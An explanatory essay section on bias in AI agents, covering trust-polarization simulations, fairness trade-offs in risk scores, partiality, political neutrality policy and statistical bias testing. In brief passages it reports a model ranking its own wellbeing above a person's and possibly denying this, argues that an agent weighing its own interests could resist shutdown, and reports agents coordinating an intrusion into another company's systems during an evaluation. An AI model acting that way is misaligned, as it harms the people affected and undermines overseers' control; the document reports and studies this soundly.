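Agents that exchange information have to judge both the claim and its source. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated populations of 100 agents that learn about both at once. Each agent holds yes-or-no opinions on a shared list of issues and has a level of distrust for every other agent. At each step one agent states an opinion and another hears it. Let *p* be the probability the listener gives to that opinion being right, and *q* the probability that the speaker reports the opposite of the truth. The listener should then have expected the statement with probability

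*Z* = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

A low *Z* means the listener is surprised, for example because a trusted source disagrees with it or a distrusted one agrees. The listener then adjusts both its opinion and its trust in the speaker, making the larger change to whichever it is less sure of. It trusts the speaker more after agreement and less after disagreement, and it moves its opinion towards a trusted speaker's and away from a distrusted one's.

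This rule is close to the best possible for one learner with one unreliable teacher. In a population, trust and agreement reinforce each other, because agents trust those who agree with them and then agree with them more. Agents that start with random opinions and random trust split into two camps, whose members trust each other and distrust the other camp. The agents have no labels at this stage, so the camps can't be based on group membership.

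Caticha and colleagues then label each agent A or B at random and make some of the agents biased. A biased listener adds an amount *b* to its perceived agreement when the speaker has the same label, and subtracts *b* when the labels differ. Perceived agreement is 0 when *p* is one half, and trust grows when it is above 0 and shrinks when it is below. With *b* at 0.5, the label can decide the matter:

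| Listener's real view of the statement | Perceived from its own group | Perceived from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Mild agreement, +0.3 | +0.8, trust grows | −0.2, trust shrinks |
| Mild disagreement, −0.3 | +0.2, trust grows | −0.8, trust shrinks |

The population ends up in one of four states, depending on the strength of the bias and the share of agents that have it:

| Bias | Resulting population |
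|---|---|
| Very weak, or in very few agents | Two camps unrelated to the labels |
| Towards the own group, in nearly all agents | Camps that follow the labels, in both trust and opinion |
| Strong and towards the own group, in about half the agents | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |
| Towards the other group, in enough agents | Distrust within groups, trust between them and no stable camps |

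No stable camps can form in the last case because members of the same group distrust one another. If three agents all distrust each other, any division into two camps puts at least two of them in the same camp.

The third state seems to last. With *b* at 1 and half of the agents biased, the match between labels and opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.033 after 500 exchanges in each direction between every pair of agents, and 0.034 after a million. With *b* at 0.5 and all agents biased, it was 0.597. The unbiased half therefore kept opinions, but not trust, from dividing along group lines. Testing agents one at a time could reveal *b* without revealing these group effects, which is a reason to test whole populations as well.

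Only part of this theory has been checked on a language model. Caticha and colleagues ran two experiments on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models Huang tested for sensitivity to wording. In the first, the model read six invented records on a question such as which of two canal locks opened first, and then the opinion of an analyst with a known track record. They measured how many more records it took to reverse the model's answer, with and without the analyst's opinion. In 94.7 percent of 550 cases, the opinion moved the model in the direction the theory predicts. In the second, the model rated how sound another agent's judgement was, before and after that agent agreed or disagreed with it. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in 86 percent of 712 cases. Caticha and colleagues fitted one scale to each experiment, so the theory did not predict the absolute size of the changes.

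These experiments support the rule for updating opinions and trust, at least in one model. The label bias and the four collective states come only from simulations of much simpler agents. Nobody gave GPT-5.6 Luna a group label in these experiments or let copies of it talk to each other. The result also depends on how the agents learn. Caticha and colleagues report that a simpler rule, Hebbian learning, does not lead to discrimination.

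### How a group of models settles on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) simulated groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same language model. In each game, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five games and did not know they were part of a group. With each of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, groups eventually agreed on one letter.

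Some letters won much more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable and each agent saw them in random order. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had shown no significant preference in their first choices. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues studied games with only two letters, such as M and Q. After a match in the first game, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched, so neither letter had an advantage yet. An advantage appeared in the third game. After two mismatches in a particular order, an agent chose M with a probability of 0.848, but after the same mismatches with M and Q exchanged, it chose Q with a probability of only 0.451.

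An agent with no preference would have given the same figure both times. The agents were therefore unbiased in their first choice but not in how they responded to experience. A tester could have found this in a single agent by giving it invented histories. Interaction within the group generated such histories and turned a slight preference into a consensus. The bias was also towards a letter, and no agent treated members of its own group better than anyone else. The experiment is good evidence that interaction can bring out a bias that a simple test misses, but it is not evidence of favouritism.

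### What a designer could change

The models of favouritism all include conditions that a designer might remove, such as visible group labels. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) found a trust bias among language-model agents when they could see group labels, but none when the labels were hidden.

Hiding labels may not prevent favouritism, however. In *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*, by Gray, Rand and colleagues, identical agents without labels formed groups that cooperated internally and defected against outsiders. This took only reciprocity and transitivity, roughly returning favours and treating a friend's friends as friends. It is debatable whether this is favouritism, because past dealings also gave the agents a reason to distrust outsiders. In a model by Hales, agents had a fixed ethnicity but could also join cultural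 groups, and they came to recognise their own group mainly by changeable cultural markers. Real agents may also need to identify each other for security, and a name or address can reveal which company runs an agent.

Contact is easier to change in software than in human society. Agents on the grid meet only their neighbours, who are mostly relatives, but a program on a network can be connected to any other. Regular contact between colours removed the bias in Köster and colleagues' experiment. But a company with thousands of agents will probably have them work mostly with each other, so uneven contact could be common unless someone prevents it.

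Caticha and colleagues built the biased update into their model. When *b* is zero, discrimination by label disappears, although the population still splits into camps. The model therefore predicts what would follow if agents were biased, but doesn't explain why they would be. Caticha and colleagues also point to an incident during a security evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had separate tasks but divided the work and adopted goals from one another. This is evidence that agents can organise in ways that testing them individually would miss, but not that they favour their own group.

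A designer also decides which agents to keep. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, each agent reproduces according to its own success. When two agents meet at a border, their chances of reproducing total 40 points if both are humanitarians, 38 if one is a humanitarian and the other an ethnocentric, and 36 if both are ethnocentrics. A developer who selected for the joint total would therefore favour humanitarians.

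But this requires control over both sides. If rival companies own the two patches, each gains a point by having its agents refuse to help the other's, whatever the other company does. If both refuse, each ends up two points worse off than if their agents had helped each other. The companies have a reason to refuse beyond mere group membership, which is profit, but their agents would still treat outsiders worse, even if they had learned nothing from people. The companies could agree to cooperate and keep a shared record of refusals. If each kept its own record instead, this would recreate the condition that produces favouritism in Nakamura and Masuda's model.

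## The case that no neutral target exists

A shared record of refusals would help the two companies only if they agreed on when an agent may refuse. One company might think its agents owe strangers as much as customers, while the other thinks they owe customers more. Each would then call the other's agents biased. People who deny that a neutral target exists think many disputes about bias are like this. In their view, "unbiased" stands for several conflicting aims, so a designer who removes a bias is choosing one aim over another.

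### Two ways to be fair to defendants

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, of bias against Black defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how the accusation and the defence from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could both be correct. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe found that, among defendants rated high risk, about the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended.

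Four numbers connect these findings. The base rate *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly rates high risk. Chouldechova shows that

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

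Suppose half of group A reoffends but only a fifth of group B. In both groups, 80 percent of the tool's high-risk ratings are correct and it misses 20 percent of reoffenders. With 1,000 people in each group, the rest follows by counting:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
| All high-risk ratings | 500 | 200 |
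| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one in group B. The tool could equalise the two rates by wrongly rating 160 people in group B as high-risk instead of 40. But only half of its 320 high-risk ratings in that group would then be correct. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take the rating less seriously for group B.

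In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The identity implies that if COMPAS's ratings had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

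*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. It starts with three conditions. The first is that among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent of each group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too.

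The conflict takes only a few lines to derive. Call the average score of reoffenders *x* and that of non-reoffenders *y*. If the scores are accurate in the sense of the first condition, a group's average score equals its base rate:

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means their base rates are equal. The only exception is a tool that predicts perfectly, giving every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to human judges as well, so replacing the tool with a person would not resolve the conflict.

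This argument against a neutral target is very strong, but it doesn't make every tool equally fair. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and how a rating is used can help decide which statistic matters. If a high-risk rating leads to jail, the people wrongly rated high-risk suffer most, which favours ProPublica's measure. If it leads to extra support, the high-risk people it misses have more reason to complain.

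The base rates may also be wrong. Courts usually record arrests, not crimes, so heavier policing of one group can make its base rate look higher. A tool could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still pass on police bias.

### Favouring family, compatriots and clients

The fairness criteria conflict even for people who want to treat both groups alike. Many people also think some groups should get special treatment. In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which he could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands of readers, or the archbishop's chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the maid were his wife or mother.

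Most readers find this monstrous. Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century critic of impartial moral theories, described a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man first works out that morality permits him to save her, he has had "one thought too many". On this view, close relationships give people reasons to act that need no impartial justification, and someone who required one for each act of loyalty would hardly be a husband or a friend.

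The case against such favouritism is that it adds to unearned advantages. Nobody earns rich parents or a rich country, so if everyone looks after their own, children who start with the most also receive the most. Defenders of impartiality can still allow some favouritism as a division of labour. Parents usually know what their children need, and a rule that parents feed their own children probably feeds more children than a rule that everyone feeds all of them. Robert Goodin defended duties to compatriots similarly, as a way of assigning duties that people owe to everyone. This defence has a limit, because outsiders have to help if a state fails its citizens.

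An agent that works for one user raises the same problem. Suppose it can book the last appointment at a clinic today. Waiting until tomorrow would cost its user 3 units of discomfort and the next person in the queue 10. If the agent multiplies its user's interests by a weight *w*, it takes the appointment when

3*w* > 10

or when *w* is more than about 3.3. With a weight of 1 it leaves the appointment to the other patient, and a wholly loyal agent takes it. Logic and probability theory do not fix *w*.

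Giving a user's interests a high weight need not be in-group favouritism if the weight comes with the job. A lawyer would argue the other side if it had hired her, and an agent can pass a similar test if it gives the same weight to whoever employs it. This defence works best when both sides have comparably good agents, as when a tenant's agent bargains with a landlord's. It works less well in the clinic queue, where nobody speaks for the other patient, or where only landlords can afford good agents. Even a loyal lawyer may not forge evidence, and an agent that favours its user also needs limits on what it may do to other people.

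### Should an agent weigh humans and machines equally?

An agent might also have to weigh human interests against those of AI systems. If a machine can suffer, the argument for equal weight is that a pain of a given intensity is equally bad whoever feels it. Favouring minds that run on neurons over minds that run on silicon then looks like another form of in-group favouritism. The philosopher Peter Singer made the same argument for animals, holding that their species is no reason to count their suffering less.

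The argument depends on machines having interests, which nobody has established. A language model trained on human writing would talk about pain whether or not it felt any, so its reports are weak evidence. Giving machines' interests less weight to reflect this uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because programs are easy to copy. Suppose each of a million copies has one chance in a thousand of feeling pain. The expected number in pain is 1,000, which would outweigh 999 people in equal pain. A company could then influence any agent that reasoned this way by running more copies.

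An agent that counts its own interests as equal to a person's may also be harder to control, because it could have a reason to resist being switched off. Designers could avoid this by having agents give machines' interests no weight, but that too is a moral position, and a harmful one if some machines turn out to suffer.

Williams defended putting humans first as a kind of loyalty, which people may feel towards their own species without claiming that it has special importance in the universe. An AI agent is not human, so loyalty to its own kind might mean putting machines first. A rule that AI agents should favour people therefore needs other support, such as the agent's role as a servant of people or doubt about machines' interests.

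### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much weight language models already give to different outcomes. They asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly, so that any tendency to choose the first option would cancel out.

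They then looked for a score for each outcome that would account for the choices. In their statistical model each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ², and the probability that the language model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 percent, and a larger gap brings the probability closer to 100. For questions about lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number *N* of lives in each country and fitted the curve

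utility = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another.

GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In a separate comparison, the model's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

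GPT-4o has no compatriots, and users in both countries rely on it, so the usual defences of partiality do not apply to it. If the measured weights are real, they would be morally wrong on most views.

The ten-to-one ratio does not necessarily show a strong preference for Japan. If the curves for two countries have the same steepness *a* and differ in height by 0.23, the exchange rate is *e*^(0.23/*a*), which is 1.26 when *a* is 1 and about 10 when *a* is 0.1. A ratio of ten can therefore also come from a slight preference in a model whose choices hardly depend on the number of lives. That insensitivity to numbers would also be a serious fault, but it would not show contempt for Americans.

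The format also left the model no way to answer that the lives were equal. Forcing models to answer in one word distorted their judgements in Huang's experiments, and swapping the order of the options removes only some of these distortions. The phrase "implied state of the world" in the question could also lead a model to make assumptions about who the people are. Assuming that people saved in Pakistan are young and have many years left might explain a preference for them, but would not easily explain the model's preference for people in Japan, whose population is older than America's.

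Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the scores predict unconstrained answers, with questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time, so the scores predict some of what models say outside the A-or-B format. But the experiment did not have GPT-4o distribute medicine or aid, and a test in which an agent actually allocates something would be much better evidence of how it weighs lives.

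Larger models had more coherent preferences. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, appeared in less than 1 percent of the cases tested in the largest models. But greater coherence did not bring equal weights.

Mazeika and colleagues propose giving models the values of a citizen assembly, a representative group of people who deliberate to reach a view. They built a synthetic assembly from US census profiles and report that training a model towards its preferences reduced political bias. An assembly is more representative than a company's staff, but its membership still matters, because a group of Americans is not an obviously neutral judge of the value of American and Japanese lives.

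### Politics has no midpoint

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be politically neutral. A position halfway between left and right is still a political position, held by moderates. Staying silent is not neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. Neutrality is also hard to check, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of the intentions behind it.

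They also give technical reasons. People with political views write and select the training data, and a model that picks its words partly at random can give a one-sided answer even if its answers are balanced on average.

These arguments count against perfect neutrality, but some systems can still be more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

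| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact instead of an opinion | Even a fact can seem like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a one-sided answer as such | The answer can still influence the reader |
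| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same treatment | Answers ignore individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's views | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Users may get confused or misled |

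Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. If a socialist and a conservative each ask an agent which candidate to vote for, uniform neutrality requires it to give both the same answer, while reflective neutrality allows it to recommend a different candidate to each. Either policy could count as unbiased for an agent that serves one user. Choosing between them again means deciding how much the agent should take its user's side, this time in matters of opinion.

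Fisher and colleagues could not avoid taking positions themselves. When they tested models from 2024 and early 2025, they decided that questions about voting procedures and universal human rights needed no balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several points of view on 68.8 percent of the rights questions, which counts as needless hedging under their standard. Someone who thinks the content of human rights is open to debate would mark the same answers as correct.

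"Impossible" is a strong word for what they show. If a model writes a poem praising one president but refuses to write one praising his successor, nearly everyone can see that treating both requests alike would be more neutral. People disagree more about how a model should handle a false claim that mostly one party believes. Correcting the claim will look biased to that party, but presenting it as one view among several will mislead users.

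### When a government defines neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), defines ideological neutrality by requiring models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not distort answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

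One of the examples in Trump's executive order on "woke" AI is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. People of any party can recognise that as an error if a user wanted a historical picture. But the only ideology the order names as a dogma is one that the president's opponents tend to support. The order counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of that ideology. Psychologists and sociologists study both, so a model that reports their findings could meet the order's demand for truth while appearing to violate its demand for neutrality. Trump said at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

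The order's details are milder than that remark suggests. It lets developers build in ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, and it lets vendors comply by disclosing material such as the standing instructions their models receive. Such disclosure is close to what Fisher and colleagues call transparency. Supporters of either party might accept it, since it shows buyers where a model leans without setting where it should lean.

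*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's memo on carrying out the order, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Under the memo, agencies mainly ask vendors for documents. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask what a vendor changed to satisfy another government's rules, which implies that other governments may want something different. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

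Federal agencies have since written the target into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause effective 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. It instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factors it chooses. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved by the clause but still worry about how it will work in practice.

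The Pentagon followed the order more closely. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the Pentagon's guidance makes compliance mandatory and gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. A vendor may therefore face different contract terms for the same model, depending on which department buys it.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

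Even if every target is somebody's choice, people can still look for a fair way to choose one. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. Nobody could then tailor the rules to their own advantage.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this on rules for an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people for a game about harvesting trees. Each participant was in a group of four with unequal fields and chose between two principles for the assistant. It could help the players with the poorest fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

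Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi had made opposite predictions about such choices. An invented example shows why both predictions are reasonable:

| Field | Trees without help | Helping the worst off | Maximising the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second poorest | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Second richest | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Richest | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Average | 7 | 8 | 9.5 |

Someone with an equal chance of getting each field can expect 9.5 trees if the assistant maximises the harvest and 8 if it helps the worst off. Harsanyi therefore expected people to choose maximising. Rawls expected them to guard against getting the worst field, where they would have 4 trees if the assistant helps the worst off and 2 if it maximises the harvest.

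The veil made participants more likely to choose the option Rawls favoured, helping the worst off. In the first study, it multiplied the odds of that choice by 9.3. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, it multiplied them by 2.6 and 2.2. A multiple of 2.6 would raise a 50 percent chance to about 72 percent.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. After the round, they gave each participant a new position and asked which principle they would now choose. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off but would now gain by switching, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now gain by switching, the figures were 29 percent and 33 percent.

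In the first study, political orientation explained at most 2.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent. Whether people mentioned fairness explained 51.2 percent, but they gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds. Still, the weak link with politics is encouraging for anyone who wants a target that people on both sides can accept.

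The veil of ignorance may not itself be neutral. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil had no clear effect. That study had only 235 participants, so the result may be due to chance. If it replicates, the outcome depends partly on the wording of the options, which is the kind of influence that Tversky and Kahneman called a bias.

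Participants also had only two principles to choose from, and the three largest samples came entirely from the United Kingdom. Before anyone can choose from behind the veil of ignorance, someone has to decide who the participants might turn out to be. A participant who might turn out to be an AI system, or a person born two centuries from now, could choose quite different rules. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can inform such a moral question but cannot settle it.

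Other critics think the veil removes too much of real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, accepts this criticism but defends the veil as a check on people's tendency to be biased by their own concerns. In this more modest use, the veil can expose rules that people support only because they know they will benefit, even if it leaves several rules to choose from.

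### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a different target, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that converge. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not get him what he wants.

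The idea resembles Firth's ideal observer, except that the improved judges are versions of actual people. It is attractive as a reply to the sceptic because the designer doesn't have to write down the right values, and because mistakes that people would disown on reflection, including many biases, should disappear. A man who favours his own group because he believes a false rumour about another group would presumably stop once he knew the truth.

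But people may not converge. Godwin and Williams were both thoughtful and well informed, yet they disagreed about whom to save from a fire. If improved versions of people still disagree, Yudkowsky's proposal gives an AI little to act on. The result may also depend on how the AI improves them. Someone who reads the best arguments for impartiality before having children might end up with different values from someone who reads them afterwards, and no fact about the person settles which order is right. The proposal describes a goal, but nobody yet has a procedure for carrying out the extrapolation.

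### Errors that nobody defends

The most practical reply is that people who disagree about what a perfectly unbiased agent would be like can often agree that one agent is less biased than another. Similarly, the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world.

The earlier tool wrongly rated 100 people in group A and 40 in group B as high risk. Suppose a better version identifies the same reoffenders but makes only 50 and 20 of these mistakes. Its high-risk ratings are correct 89 percent of the time in both groups, up from 80, so it still meets Northpointe's definition of fairness. The false-positive rates fall from 20 and 5 percent to 10 and 2.5, which halves the gap that troubled ProPublica. Both sides can therefore prefer the new tool without giving up their definitions of fairness.

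No moral theory recommends giving opposite advice on the same decision because a question contains the word "not", or choosing a pair of gambles that is $10 worse than the alternative whatever happens. Many of the failures in earlier sections are of this kind, and a developer can correct them without deciding how much parents owe their children.

Some moral standards also have wide support. Google DeepMind (2020) suggests human rights as a basis for AI because they can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. An agent that helped someone enslave another person would violate the standards of all four. There is less agreement when rights conflict, for example when one person's free speech threatens another's safety.

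The sceptic is therefore right about only some questions. When a correction helps by one standard and hurts by another, somebody has to choose between them, and the choice will favour some people over others. The clinic's booking agent cannot act without some value of *w*, and that value cannot be derived from a list of agreed errors. But its developer can publish the value, so that both the user and the next patient in the queue know whom the agent favours.

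## How freedom from bias is specified and tested

A developer who publishes the weight an agent gives its user still has to show that the agent applies that weight. Any claim that an agent is unbiased also needs evidence. "Free of bias" is too vague to test directly, so researchers break it down into narrower properties that they can test in experiments.

### Four testable properties

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
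|---|---|---|
| Invariance to irrelevant details | The decision stays the same when a detail that should not matter changes | An agent recommends whichever of two boilers comes first in the list |
| Agreement with a known answer | The answer matches one that logic, arithmetic or the facts settle | An agent puts a patient's risk at 90 percent when the correct figure is 9 |
| Coherence across related choices | The answers fit together, even if each is defensible alone | An agent gives a bridge a 30 percent chance of opening late, and a 35 percent chance of opening late because of a strike |
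| Equal treatment of matched cases | Cases that differ only in group membership get the same decision | An agent offers a flat to Emma but not to Fatima, who has the same income and references |

Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a test detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is then 90 ÷ 981, or about 9 percent. An agent that answers 90 percent has ignored how rare the disease is.

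Few problems outside textbooks have known answers. Nobody knows which applicant would make the best tenant, for example, but a tester can still swap the applicants' names and see whether the decision changes. Invariance and equal treatment are therefore the most widely usable properties. However, a useless agent can also satisfy them, since one that rejects every applicant is unaffected by an applicant's name. Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant, which again raises the sceptic's question of whose standard applies.

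### Sixty changed decisions

Suppose a tester gives a hiring agent 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one has a name suggesting group A and the other has a name suggesting group B. The agent makes the same decision on both applications in 940 pairs. In the other 60, it accepts only the group A applicant 40 times and only the group B applicant 20 times.

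If the agent had no preference between the groups, each of the 60 changed decisions would be like a coin toss. A would win about 30 of them, give or take

√(60 × ½ × ½) ≈ 3.9

and 40 is 2.6 times that distance from 30. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 1.3 percent, or 1 in 74. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though not an impossible one. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

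The 940 unchanged pairs affect the size of the bias but not the probability. A gained 20 more jobs than B over 1,000 pairs, an advantage of 2 percentage points. With the same 60 changes in only 100 pairs, the probability would still be 1.3 percent, but the advantage would be 20 points.

Some of the 60 changes may be noise, which the tester can measure by submitting identical pairs. If noise accounts for 40 of the changes, about 20 will have gone each way, which leaves 20 changes that all favour A. The coin-toss calculation also requires independent pairs. If the tester made all 1,000 pairs from the same five CVs, one odd phrase in a CV could produce dozens of changes, and the evidence would be much weaker.

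Failing to find a bias is not enough to show that an agent is fair, because a small test can easily miss a serious bias. With only 10 changed decisions, chance alone produces a split of 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time. A large test with no changed decisions is more informative. If an agent changed its decision in 1 percent of pairs, a test of 300 pairs would reveal at least one change 95 percent of the time. An agent that makes no changes in 300 pairs therefore probably changes its decision less than 1 percent of the time, at least on pairs of that kind.

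### Testing thirty biases at once

Researchers often call a result significant if chance would produce one as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. An agent with no biases that takes tests for 30 of them will then produce on average

30 × 0.05 = 1.5

false alarms. If the tests are independent, it has a 79 percent chance of at least one. Anyone who publishes only the significant results will make this agent look biased.

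One correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.17 percent. The split of 40 to 20 would no longer count as significant, and the tester would need at least 43 to 17. The stricter threshold makes real biases easier to miss. When new test cases are easy to produce, it is better to repeat only the tests that showed a significant result, because each false positive has a 5 percent chance of recurring.

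The problem grows when researchers look for biases that nobody listed in advance. For *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026), three models wrote tens of thousands of short stories about characters of different genders, races and religions. Another model listed each character's traits, and a statistical test with a 5 percent threshold picked out traits that were more common in some groups. This found links that a fixed questionnaire might miss, such as one between being Asian and struggling to communicate. But among 1,000 traits with no connection to any group, about 50 would pass the same threshold by chance, so a surprising link needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

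### The CogBias benchmark

In April 2026 a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, brought several of these properties together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, a separate project from Huang's study of yes-or-no questions, sort cognitive biases into four families and take the questions for each from an existing collection. They tested three models from 2024 with the randomness turned off. Each family has its own kind of pair and its own score:

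| Family | What differs within a pair | Score | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | One version adds a trigger, such as an arbitrary number | Average shift in an estimate from 0 to 100 | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing | The order of two texts to compare | Choices that depend on the order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Whether the text reveals which person the question is about | Correct "cannot be determined" answers when it does not | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
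| Response | The order of the options in an opinion question | First option chosen (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

The models' strong pull towards the first option is the clearest result. The other results need more careful interpretation. An average shift can hide large errors, because a model that moved up 20 points on half the questions and down 20 on the rest would have an average shift of zero. Huang and colleagues therefore also count an answer as biased if it moves by more than 10 points, which happened in 19.8 percent of cases. The information-processing family has only 100 questions, too few to be sure that Llama did better than Qwen.

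In the social family, a wrong answer doesn't always follow a stereotype. One question mentions a British and a Japanese friend at a gathering and asks which of them was rude. Suppose a model wrongly names somebody in 10 out of 100 such questions, following the stereotype 6 times and going against it 4 times. Its accuracy is 90 percent, and its stereotype score is (6 − 4) ÷ 100, or 2 percent. Huang and colleagues found stereotype scores close to zero, partly because the models often refused to answer.

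They define a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from a computable correct answer. The judgment family doesn't really meet this definition, because its "correct" answer is the model's own answer without the trigger. In one pair, the model estimates whether a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed, and the second version adds that another company's similar line raised its market share by 25 percent. A sensible forecaster might well raise the estimate after learning this, but a large enough increase counts as bias.

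There is also a problem with a second score for the response family, called position independence:

1 − 2 × |share of first options chosen − 0.5|

A model that ignores position is meant to score 1, but on these questions it would choose the first option 36.8 percent of the time and score only 0.74. A model that chose the first option half the time would score 1. It is more reliable to compare how often a model chooses the first option directly with 36.8 percent.

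### Why direct questions mislead

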